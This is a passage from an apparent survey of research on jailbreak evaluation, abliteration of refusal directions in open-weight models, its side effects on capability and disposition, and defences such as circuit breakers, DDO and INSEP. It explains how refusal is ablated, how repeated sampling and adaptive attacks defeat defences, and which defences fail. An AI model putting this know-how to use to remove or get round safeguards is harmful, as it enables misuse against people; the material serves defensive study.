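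*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. On the first set, which had 400 answers, the HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. The best judge, JADES, reached 92.3% by splitting each request into smaller questions and scoring the answer to each.

The second set contained 330 answers without explicit refusals. JailbreakBench's method agreed with people on 85.5% of them, but calling every attack a failure would have scored 78%. Of the answers it marked as successful, people agreed on only 64.7%. Mu ran every judge except HarmBench's on the same underlying model, so the results compare the scoring instructions rather than the judges as released. JADES came first on both sets, though its developers also created the first set of answers, which may have helped it there.

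*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found automated judges to be much less reliable. The team attacked four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and collected 6,642 answers that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5. People considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. Four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier, did little better than chance on average.

The difference probably comes from which answers each study used. Ordinary test sets include many plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The 6,642 answers had all already passed one judge, and some came from attacks that made up to 10,000 attempts on a request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. The 22% therefore isn't a general estimate of StrongREJECT's accuracy, but it is a strong reason for caution about attacks that repeat attempts until an answer passes a judge.

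Human labellers also need a definition of success. In this study, they labelled whether the model complied, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful. An expert judging whether the instructions would work might disagree. On a sample of 90 assignments, the team agreed with its hired labellers 95% of the time, which is evidence that the labels are consistent but does not test whether compliance is the right definition of success.

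One remedy is to have people check a sample of the answers that the judge counted as successes, then multiply the reported success rate by the share they confirm. If a judge reports 80% success and people confirm half of the sample, the corrected rate is 40%. This correction misses any harmful answers that the judge labelled safe.

### One attempt or many

A single-attempt success rate counts one answer per request. Cumulative success counts a request as broken if any of $K$ answers succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is:

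$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) applies the same calculation to an attack that keeps the best of 392 attempts and gets 98%. Comparing that figure with another attack's single-attempt success rate would provide very little evidence about which attack is better.

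The average single-attempt success rate isn't enough to predict cumulative success. A rate of 10% could mean that every request has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, or that a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. After 20 attempts, cumulative success would be 88% in the first case and 10% in the second.

When someone has stored $M$ answers to a request and $k$ of them were successful, there is no need to assume a fixed probability. The chance that a random selection of $N$ contains at least one success is:

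$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}$$

If 5 of 100 answers are successes, a random sample of 10 has about a 42% chance of containing at least one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this figure describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ. In one of its experiments, the prompt was always the same and the model always chose its most likely token, so the hundred attempts were nearly identical. Counting the distinct answers shows this repetition.

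Repeated sampling can get past a model's refusals without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, none of the three scoring methods counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, the keyword search counted a success for all 50 requests, the classifier for 80% and the StrongREJECT instructions for 50%. An informal reading put the figure at about 42%. An attack that gets many attempts should therefore be compared with an unattacked model that gets the same number. The test of Activation Surgery on Llama 4 Scout lacked this control.

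More attempts also mean more false alarms. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless answers as successes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers is 87%.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, a rewording attack succeeded on 64% of requests and a fictional scenario on 32%, but the rewording attack could generate up to 25 answers per request and the scenario only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each up to five answers, the scenario succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewording attack on 16%. This change also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole reversal.

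### Scoring a model that is safe only because it is broken

A model that produces gibberish gives no harmful answers. To avoid rewarding this, Brugere and colleagues combine several measurements into one score:

$$\text{Composite} = (1-\text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

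Harm is the average StrongREJECT score under five attacks. Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The last factor compares the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test with that of the undefended model. The minimum in the middle stops a good result on one kind of behaviour from making up for a bad result on another.

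The table applies the formula to Gemma 2 2B, with and without a defence called AMRA.

| Measurement | No defence | AMRA |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm under attack | 0.283 | 0.007 |
| Coherence | 1.000 | 0.186 |
| Directness | 0.996 | 0.170 |
| 1 − over-refusal | 0.921 | 0.545 |
| MMLU accuracy | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| Composite | 0.660 | 0.083 |

Judged only on harm, AMRA was the best of the seven defences on this model. But only 17% of its replies addressed the question, and its MMLU accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The formula therefore gives it a score of 0.993 × 0.170 × (0.285/0.582) = 0.083, far below the undefended model's 0.717 × 0.921 × 1 = 0.660.

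The composite score is useful for catching broken models, but halving the MMLU ratio lowers it as much as halving the safety term, and someone worried mainly about misuse might disagree with that weighting. A middling score could belong to a capable but unsafe model or to a safe but damaged one, so the separate measurements should be published too. Another reason to publish them is that the team designed the score that ranked its own defence first.

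### The average run and the best run

Averaging over attacks can hide a serious weakness. On the undefended Gemma model, four of the five attacks gave harm scores of at most 0.185, while Heretic, a tool that automatically searches for good ablation settings, reached 0.847. If the composite uses the worst attack instead of the average, the model's score falls from 0.660 to 0.141.

The average measures how a model performs against a range of attacks. The worst case is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, since someone with the weights can try many attacks and keep whichever altered model works best. Similarly, when a single attack is run with many settings, the average result shows how dependable it is, and the best shows what it can achieve after a search.

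The best run's score is also partly due to luck. Suppose 40 settings all have a true success rate of 50%, and someone tests each on 100 requests. If the results vary independently, the best one will score about 61% on average, but on a fresh set of requests it would score around 50%. Researchers should therefore choose the best setting on one set of requests and report its result on another, along with the number of settings they tried.

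### TamperBench

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, measures the worst case. Its main test covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. The models include base models, chat models and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two use harmless text and represent accidental damage. Three use harmful examples; one changes all the weights, one trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, and one uses a French translation of the examples. Another three, called jailbreak-tuning, add a fixed framing to the harmful examples, such as a claim of educational purpose. The ninth is an embedding attack with 20 extra vectors.

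For each model and each fine-tuning attack, an automated search ran 40 trials with different settings. The embedding attack used fixed settings because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as fine-tuning. The search therefore ran about 6,700 trials, rather than the 7,560 that 40 trials for every pairing of model and attack would give.

After each search, the team discarded trials in which the model lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. From the rest, it kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score. Without this limit, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro and would have been much less useful to an attacker. The limit is approximate because the team used only 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the limit allows a loss of 4.5 points, and sampling error can be nearly as large.

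Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst case ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning with the educational framing averaged 0.84 and gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was close behind, at 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 when it used an adapter. The embedding attack was comparatively weak on the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models, but it was the only attack run without a search.

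These scores measure how harmful a model's answers can become, not how much an attack changed the model. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, already scored 0.64 before any attack. A lower score also doesn't always mean better protection. Averaged over the harmful attacks, the 0.6-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.84, yet they refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower mostly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

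The scores also depend on the judge. The 0.74 comes from a general model following StrongREJECT's instructions. With a smaller judge, fine-tuned to imitate those scores, the average over the harmful attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.76 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The team chose the best trials by the same score it reported, which probably raises the maxima slightly.

None of this seems large enough to overturn the main result. In a small manual check, Llama-3-8B-Instruct replied directly to five of ten harmful requests before fine-tuning with an adapter and to all ten afterwards. The team did not grade how harmful those replies were. Smaller searches on two larger models gave similar results, with scores of up to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

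### Responsible practice

Research on removing safeguards can help people misuse models, so researchers have to decide what to test and publish. If they use public benchmarks, they don't have to write new harmful requests, and others can repeat the test. Brugere and colleagues used only public prompt collections. They quote one answer that complied with a harmful request, and chose one about stealing Christmas decorations from a neighbour's lawn.

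Many research questions can be studied without harmful content. Proud and Fram studied removable refusals with geography questions, and Cywiński and colleagues studied concealment with a secret word. These proxies are most reliable for questions about mechanisms. They are less informative about real risk, since a model may have learned to refuse geography questions in a few hours of fine-tuning but dangerous ones through much longer safety training.

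Researchers can usually report success rates without printing the answers behind them. Isaac and Gervais published their test software, scoring code, cleaned-up prompts and overall results, but withheld the altered models, the trained adapters and the answers in which a model complied with a misuse request. For high-risk audits, they prefer changing activations during a run because this leaves no altered model to copy. Nguyen and colleagues say that people who label harmful answers need protection from unnecessary exposure to them.

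Withholding models makes results harder to check. Releasing them publicly, as with Che and colleagues' unlearned models, lets other teams find weaknesses that the original team missed. The case for release is strongest when an altered model is no more dangerous than one people can already download. Brugere and colleagues made a similar decision to name the defences that fail. Doing so could help an attacker choose a target, but they judged that keeping quiet would leave developers relying on protection that does not work.

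## What removing refusal does to the rest of the model

A weight edit that removes a refusal direction applies to every input, including requests the model would never have refused. The damage to other behaviour depends on what else the model uses that direction for.

Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the model represents a carried digit in a sum along (0, 1, 0). An activation of (0, 5, 0) has a component of 4 along the refusal direction, so ablation subtracts (2.4, 3.2, 0) and leaves (−2.4, 1.8, 0). The signal for the carried digit falls from 5 to 1.8, and the first number, which may represent something else, changes from 0 to −2.4. A feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the refusal direction loses a share $c^2$ of its strength. The loss is 64% when $c$ is 0.8 and 1% when $c$ is 0.1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions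 are nearly at right angles, so ablation could barely affect most abilities but badly damage a few.

### The early claim of minimal damage

Arditi and colleagues concluded that their edit had "minimal effect on other capabilities". They compared edited and original models on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions). For the largest model in each of five families, scores on the first three tests changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. On TruthfulQA, all five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower after the edit.

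The drop appears in every model family, which makes it harder to attribute to chance than a drop of that size in one model. The team points out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. Four of these five models have at least 34 billion parameters, so the results are a limited guide to smaller models.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) provides evidence that ablating the refusal direction leaves general knowledge largely intact. On 1,000 MMLU questions, accuracy changed by less than one point in five models of 8 billion to 27 billion parameters and fell by 2.1 points in Qwen3-32B. But each answer was a single letter, so the test could not detect damage that builds up over a long answer.

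### Losses in mathematics and programming

Mathematics problems are more sensitive because one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time solves about 74% of ten-step problems, but at 94% per step it solves about 54%.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) examined four public abliteration tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. FailSpy worked on only five of the models. The paper compares mathematics scores for the other three tools on three models. Heretic searches automatically for good settings, while DECCP and ErisForge make the edit in a single pass.

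| Model | Original GSM8K score | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | −4.5 points | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9% | −18.8 | +1.5 | −0.4 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of these changes could be noise. The 18.8-point loss is too large to be noise, and it accounts for most of Heretic's average loss of 7.8 points. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some internal mechanisms. If they do in Yi, a tool can avoid the overlap, because the other two tools left Yi's score almost unchanged.

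However, the study reports refusal rates only for Heretic, so DECCP and ErisForge may have done less damage because they removed less refusal. A fair comparison would require adjusting each tool until the edited models refused equally often. The results also come from single runs.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested many more edits on newer and larger models. Across 42 edited models of 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. This is good evidence that large losses are unusual. But some models lost little because their edits had little effect. The selection procedure allowed only edits that barely changed the first word of replies to harmless prompts, and the edited models still refused 31.5% of harmful requests on average.

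A stronger edit did much more damage to one model, Gemma 4 31B. This model rescales the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore part of the component that a weight edit has removed. Correcting for this lowered refusals by a further 19.9 points but left the model's average score 21.4 points below the original. Its scores on two programming tests fell by 53.0 and 33.6 points while its school mathematics score hardly changed, so mathematics is not always the first ability to decline.

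Removing more refusal does not have to lower a model's scores so much. Public edits of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B refused 1.4% and 0.7% of harmful requests, compared with 14.0% and 10.8% for the best of Young's edits. The public edits' average scores stayed within a point of the original models' scores.

The usual check for side effects predicts these losses poorly. Heretic measures how much an edit changes first-token probabilities on harmless prompts. Across 56 modified models, Young found essentially no correlation between that measure and lost capability (−0.03). The first token of a solution is weak evidence of whether the model can still do the arithmetic that follows. Measuring the change over whole answers worked better, with a correlation of −0.48.

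These tests ran with reasoning switched off. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ablation generally made reasoning models worse at harmless reasoning tasks, so the average losses may be larger in models that write long chains of thought than the small ones measured here.

### Whether careless editing is to blame

A possible defence of abliteration is that careless editing causes the damage. The Yi results are consistent with this for mathematics. A 2026 comparison tested the argument on TruthfulQA with two edits of Qwen3.5-27B, a popular one published by huihui-ai and a new one that followed the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues.

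The public edit used a simple script that takes the direction from the last token at one fixed layer, without checking what removing it does. The careful edit used the full search over candidate directions. The table gives scores for two versions of TruthfulQA. The first measures how often the model prefers the one true answer, and the second measures how much probability it gives to all the true answers.

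| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | One true answer | All true answers | Refusals of 39 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 58.4% | 35 |
| Simple edit | 34.5% | 51.3% | 7 |
| Careful edit | 35.3% | 52.2% | 0 |

The careful edit recovered only 0.9 of the 7.0 points lost on the second version, or about 12%. It also removed more refusal than the simple edit, so its smaller loss was not due to weaker removal. For this model, most of the loss seems to come from removing the refusal direction at all. However, the careful edit only chose the direction better, and a weaker edit might have lost fewer points. The comparison also covers only one model and uses the benchmark on which Arditi and colleagues had already found a consistent drop.

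Careless editing thus plausibly explains some lost mathematical ability, but it does not explain the drop on TruthfulQA well. The caution that makes a model refuse may also stop it from repeating popular falsehoods. Removing that caution need not make a model less truthful on every subject, since Casademunt and colleagues found that abliterated Qwen models stated more true facts about censored topics than the originals did.

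### Changes in disposition

An edited model can keep its test scores and still make different choices. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes by having models predict whether a share price would rise or fall over the next week, a task where skill hardly matters. Each of four models made five predictions per week for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Over 18 weeks, this produced 21,600 predictions.

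The models were Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an abliterated version of each by huihui-ai. All four received the same analyst reports and debate transcript. Each had to predict a rise or a fall, choose a time horizon, rate its confidence from 0 to 1 and write one sentence arguing against its decision. The original models never refused the task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
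|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Choice of a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals, but the extra optimism did not improve their predictions. Each pair saw the same evidence, and the gap in optimism also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so rising prices do not explain it. Damaged instruction following is also an unlikely cause, because every reply had the required format and the two Qwen models did equally well on the other checks.

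The result about optimism is the strongest because Fafuła preregistered the prediction. The findings about wording are exploratory because the list of uncertainty words was compiled after the experiment. Fafuła emphasises that confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average confidence barely changed, although the share of its predictions at 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%.

The experiment is good evidence that these two downloadable models decide differently from their originals, at least in this role and in Polish. It is weaker evidence that removing refusal caused the shifts. The experiment had no control edit, such as removing another direction with a similar effect on the activations, so any disturbance of that size might have made the models more optimistic. The publisher's procedure is not fully public and may have included other changes. Two edits by one publisher are also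 too few to show that abliteration generally makes models optimistic. The apparent optimism might instead be a general tendency to be positive or agreeable.

### Willingness and ability

For someone who wants useful answers, lost ability matters only in combination with the refusals removed:

$$P(\text{correct answer}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answers})$$

Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of questions but would get 80% right if it answered them all. It answers only 8% of the set correctly. If an edit stops all the refusals but lowers accuracy to 60%, the share of correct answers rises to 60%. An edit can therefore seriously damage a model and still leave an attacker much better off. If the model hardly ever refused before the edit, the same damage leaves the attacker with fewer correct answers.

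*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) separates refusal from inability in coding models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. It uses a programming task that safety training can lead a model to refuse. Before abliteration, the largest model refused every request and the smallest refused almost none. Abliteration reduced refusals to zero or nearly zero in all three. The smallest model then succeeded on 25% to 48% of the tasks, depending on the test set, compared with 89% to 90% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 88% to 97% for the largest.

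Removing refusal evidently did not give the smallest model the skill it lacked. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because the team used different editing settings for different model sizes and ran compressed versions of the models, which may have hurt the smallest one more.

A reply that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing harmful. In Young's 2026 study, a classifier found harmful content in 75.1% of the replies that the larger edited models gave without refusing. That figure doesn't measure whether the content was correct. Young cites experiments that made correctness easier to check by training models to refuse harmless topics. Jailbreaking those models lowered their accuracy by as much as 92%. That is the worst case for jailbreaks in general, and abliteration typically does far less damage.

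### How widely edited models circulate

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. The count covers every method of removing safeguards, including fine-tuning. About 41% of all entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many home computers.

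Producers released about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before Heretic reduced removing refusal to a single command in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Deleting an original leaves other accounts' copies in place, although three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies.

These totals are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to classify the entries and did not check its accuracy against human labels. A year earlier, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 uncensored models. They averaged 15,461 downloads, but only about 8% had more than 10,000, so a small share of the models accounted for much of the total.

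Most of the files that 10a Labs counted are compressed, and compression can change behaviour too. Fafuła discarded a pilot experiment because it compared original and edited models that had been compressed with different software. The pilot had suggested that abliteration removes low-confidence answers, but with uncompressed files the edited Gemma gave more of them. Measurements on a full-precision edited model may therefore not apply to the version that most people run.

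## Defences and how well they hold

Removing refusal usually does little damage to a model's abilities, so side effects are a weak deterrent. A developer who wants an open-weight model to keep refusing has to build the protection into the weights before release.

Abliteration estimates a refusal direction from a model's activations and then removes it. Some defences train the model to keep refusing after the removal. Others make the estimate less accurate by adding a false signal or shrinking the real one. One recent method trains the model to give wrong answers if the attack succeeds.

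### Training refusal to survive an attack

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to stop a model from continuing a harmful answer even after it has started one. Their method, representation rerouting, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, training turns the activations at right angles to the original ones. On harmless text, it keeps them where they were:

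$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{harm}},\,h^{0}_{\text{harm}})\big) + c_r\,\big\lVert h_{\text{safe}} - h^{0}_{\text{safe}}\big\rVert$$

The superscript 0 marks the original model's activations. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ shift during training from rerouting alone to weighting both terms equally. Suppose the original activation on a harmful text is (5, 5, 2). Before training, the new model has the same activation, so the cosine is 1. If training moves it to (5, −5, 0), the cosine is 0 and so is the first term.

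On Llama-3-8B, rerouting lowered the average success rate across a range of attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%. Success fell from 84.9% to 3.3% for prefilling and from 80.4% to 9.6% for an embedding attack. The model's score on MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of 10, hardly changed, going from 8.05 to 8.00.

The following month, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers with an embedding attack adapted to the defence (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*). Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run an embedding attack. Zou and colleagues had called such attacks an unrealistically strong threat, which is true for a service that accepts only text.

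Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained models to withstand optimised latent perturbations. They perturbed four layers at once, with each perturbation chosen to elicit a harmful reply. In the earlier three-number example, a perturbation of length 5 moved a harmful request from (5, 5, 2) to (2, 1, 2). This training would teach the model to refuse at (2, 1, 2) as well.

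On Llama-3-8B, combining this with training against embedding attacks cut the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8% and that of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%. Ordinary refusal training on similar data reduced these rates to 13.5% and 3.9%, so the adversarial part explains only some of the improvement. The combined training also lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%, while ordinary refusal training did not lower it. None of the six attacks tested changed the model's activations or weights.

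ReFAT, the method of *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, uses directional ablation instead of an optimiser's search for attacks. Each such training step ablates the refusal direction, which changes an activation of (5, 5, 2) to roughly (0.8, −0.6, 2), and then updates the weights to make refusal more likely despite the ablation. Because the refusal direction moves as the weights change, ReFAT recomputes it every four steps.

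DeepRefusal ablates refusal directions during fine-tuning, which forces the model to learn to refuse by other means. Extended-refusal training spreads a refusal over many tokens. The evidence for both is thin. According to a survey by Brugere and colleagues, the original tests of each included only one kind of abliteration. The extended-refusal tests covered three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and did not compare the method with any other defence.

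Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* proposes, simulates the weight edit itself. At each step, the software abliterates the model one layer at a time and keeps the edited copy in which harmful answers become most likely. It then computes a loss on that copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}} = -\log\big(\mathrm{CE}(\tilde{\theta}) + \varepsilon\big)$$

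Here $\tilde{\theta}$ stands for the edited weights, $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy of a harmful answer, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If the harmful answer becomes much less likely, so that its cross-entropy rises from 0.5 to 4, the loss falls from 0.69 to −1.39. The software applies the gradient of this loss to the original weights. A second term keeps the unedited model refusing.

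On Gemma 3 1B with no other defence, ART lowered the success of abliteration from 93% to 49% on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests. It lowered the success of abliteration combined with prefilling from 96% to 67%. Refusals of harmless instructions rose from 0% to 11%. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART lowered the success of abliteration from 99% to 65%. These are real improvements, but an attack that works on half or two-thirds of requests would still satisfy most attackers.

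### Misleading the attacker's estimate

A defender can also make the refusal direction harder to find while leaving refusal itself as it is. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits the weights so that the model writes its refusal signal along random substitute directions, then corrects the matrices that read the signal so that they still respond to it. This defence, AMRA, left Gemma 2 2B barely able to answer questions in Brugere and colleagues' tests. Truong's own results are modest. After abliteration, the defended Llama-3-8B scored 2.16 points higher on refusal than the undefended model. The gain on Gemma 2 9B was 14.70 points, but that model lost more usefulness.

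Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, plant a false signal instead. Their method (DDO), released in September 2026, rewrites a few little-used units in the MLP blocks. Each rewritten unit reads the component $a$ along the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ and adds a decoy to the residual stream:

$$\text{decoy} = s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u, \qquad u \perp \hat{r}$$

The numbers $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength, and $u$ is a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction. The logistic function $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. The decoy is large when $a$ is large and positive, as it is for harmful requests, and close to zero when $a$ is slightly negative.

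In the earlier example, the harmful and harmless means had components of 4.8 and −0.2 along the refusal direction. With $s$ and $\beta$ both set to 1, the decoy has a strength of about 22.8 for the harmful mean and 0.02 for the harmless mean. If $u$ is (0, 0, 1), the attacker measures a difference in means of about (3, 4, 22.8) instead of (3, 4, 0). Its cosine similarity with the true refusal direction is only 0.21, so ablating it would remove about 5% of a pure refusal signal.

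The geometry alone does not protect the model, though. If an activation contains refusal and decoy in the same proportions as the attacker's estimate, ablation removes both. That may be why decoys in random directions at right angles to refusal lowered the success rate only from 85.1% to 72.3%. DDO therefore also trains the decoy directions against a simulated attack, which estimates a direction from the defended model and ablates it. Training adjusts the decoys to minimise ablation's effect on the output, while other terms in the loss preserve refusals and harmless answers.

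The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, and its last column shows how many harmless requests the model answers when they look harmful. RepBend is another defence that reshapes activations through training.

| Defence | Success of ordinary ablation | Success of Heretic | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
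| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

All five defences look strong against ordinary ablation. Latent adversarial training and ReFAT offered almost no protection against Heretic, the automated tool, and both made the model refuse many harmless requests. DDO protected the model much better and reduced its general ability only slightly, with MMLU accuracy falling from 68.1% to 66.8%.

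Every defence failed against attackers who knew about it and adapted to it, with worst-case attack success rates of 58% for RepBend, 60% for ReFAT, 65% for DDO and 75% for circuit breakers. The attacks also did some damage to the models. By the last stage, the DDO model's MT-Bench score was 5.82, compared with 7.89 for the original model before any attack.

The 1.8% also comes from a version of DDO with one decoy per layer, while the 65% in the adaptive test comes from a version with eight groups of decoys. Several decoys protect against a wider range of attacks, but they share a limited total strength. If that total is $B$, each of $k$ equal decoys can have a strength of at most $B/\sqrt{k}$, so four decoys are each half as strong as one. In a separate experiment, going from one group to four raised the success rate of ordinary ablation from 10% to 27%.

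DDO kept the success rate of ordinary ablation below 10% in six model families. Circuit breakers were much less consistent, with rates of 0% on Yi-1.5 9B and 77.6% on Qwen3-8B. Some of that difference may come from tuning, because Muhamed and colleagues tried 30 configurations of DDO for each model and only three to five of each rival. They emphasise that DDO needs little compute, about two minutes on one GPU per configuration. Thirty configurations would take about an hour, which is still short compared with defences that need between 1 and 15 hours per configuration.

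### Shrinking the signal itself

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, makes harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction that an attacker would measure. It defines their separability at a layer as:

$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmful}}[p] + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmless}}[p]}$$

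Here $p$ is an activation's component along the difference in means. With means of 4.8 and −0.2 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, as in the earlier example of optimal transport, the separability is 25/(4 + 1) = 5. If training lowers the harmful mean to 0.8 without changing the standard deviations, the separability falls to 1/5 = 0.2. Dividing by the variances prevents training from lowering the separability just by shrinking all the activations.

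Low separability would be easy to achieve by destroying the model's ability to recognise harm, so the full loss has three more terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d\,\frac{d}{d_0} + \lambda_r R + \lambda_c C + \lambda_p P$$

The separability at the start of training is $d_0$. The term $R$ is low when the model still gives the original's refusals, and $C$ is low when it still gives the original's answers to harmless prompts. $P$ is low when the model refuses even after someone has written a compliant opening for its reply. At each step, the software draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, selects the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, and updates a small adapter to bring the two groups closer together.

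On Llama-3.2-1B, the training worked as intended. The difference in means ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterwards, which is about chance. Another linear direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, which is probably necessary for the model to keep refusing the right requests. Ablating that direction gave a harm score of only 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model does not seem to use it to refuse.

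Brugere and colleagues then compared seven defences on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The composite score rewards low harm, useful replies and retained knowledge. The harm scores are averages across the models, except those in the last column, which come from a separate test of 100 fine-tuning steps on Llama-3.2-1B.

| Defence | Composite | Harm, average of five attacks | Harm, Heretic | Harm after fine-tuning |
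|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.717 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.308 | 0.571 | 0.705 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.352 | 0.371 | 0.762 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.225 | 0.506 | 0.790 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.377 | 0.645 | 0.759 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.499 | 0.820 | 0.727 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.586 | 0.704 | 0.769 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.162 | 0.215 | 0.716 |

The team included Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, in case it also helped against abliteration. Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least one model. INSEP had the highest composite score on all eight models when the team averaged over attacks, and on seven when it counted only the worst attack.

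The size of INSEP's lead is less certain than its rank. The team chose INSEP's default settings through experiments on these models, but ran the rival methods with their published defaults. When the team searched 100 configurations of five of the methods, the best circuit-breaker model scored 0.763 on Qwen2.5-7B, up from 0.459. INSEP scored 0.864 on that model with its defaults, so its lead shrank to about a quarter of the original margin.

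The team also retrained INSEP with parts of the loss removed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the composite score fell from 0.878 to 0.705 without the separability term and to 0.774 without the term for compliant openings. Without the term that preserves harmless answers, the model gave even fewer harmful answers, but the score fell to 0.486 because many of its replies were incoherent or unnecessary refusals.

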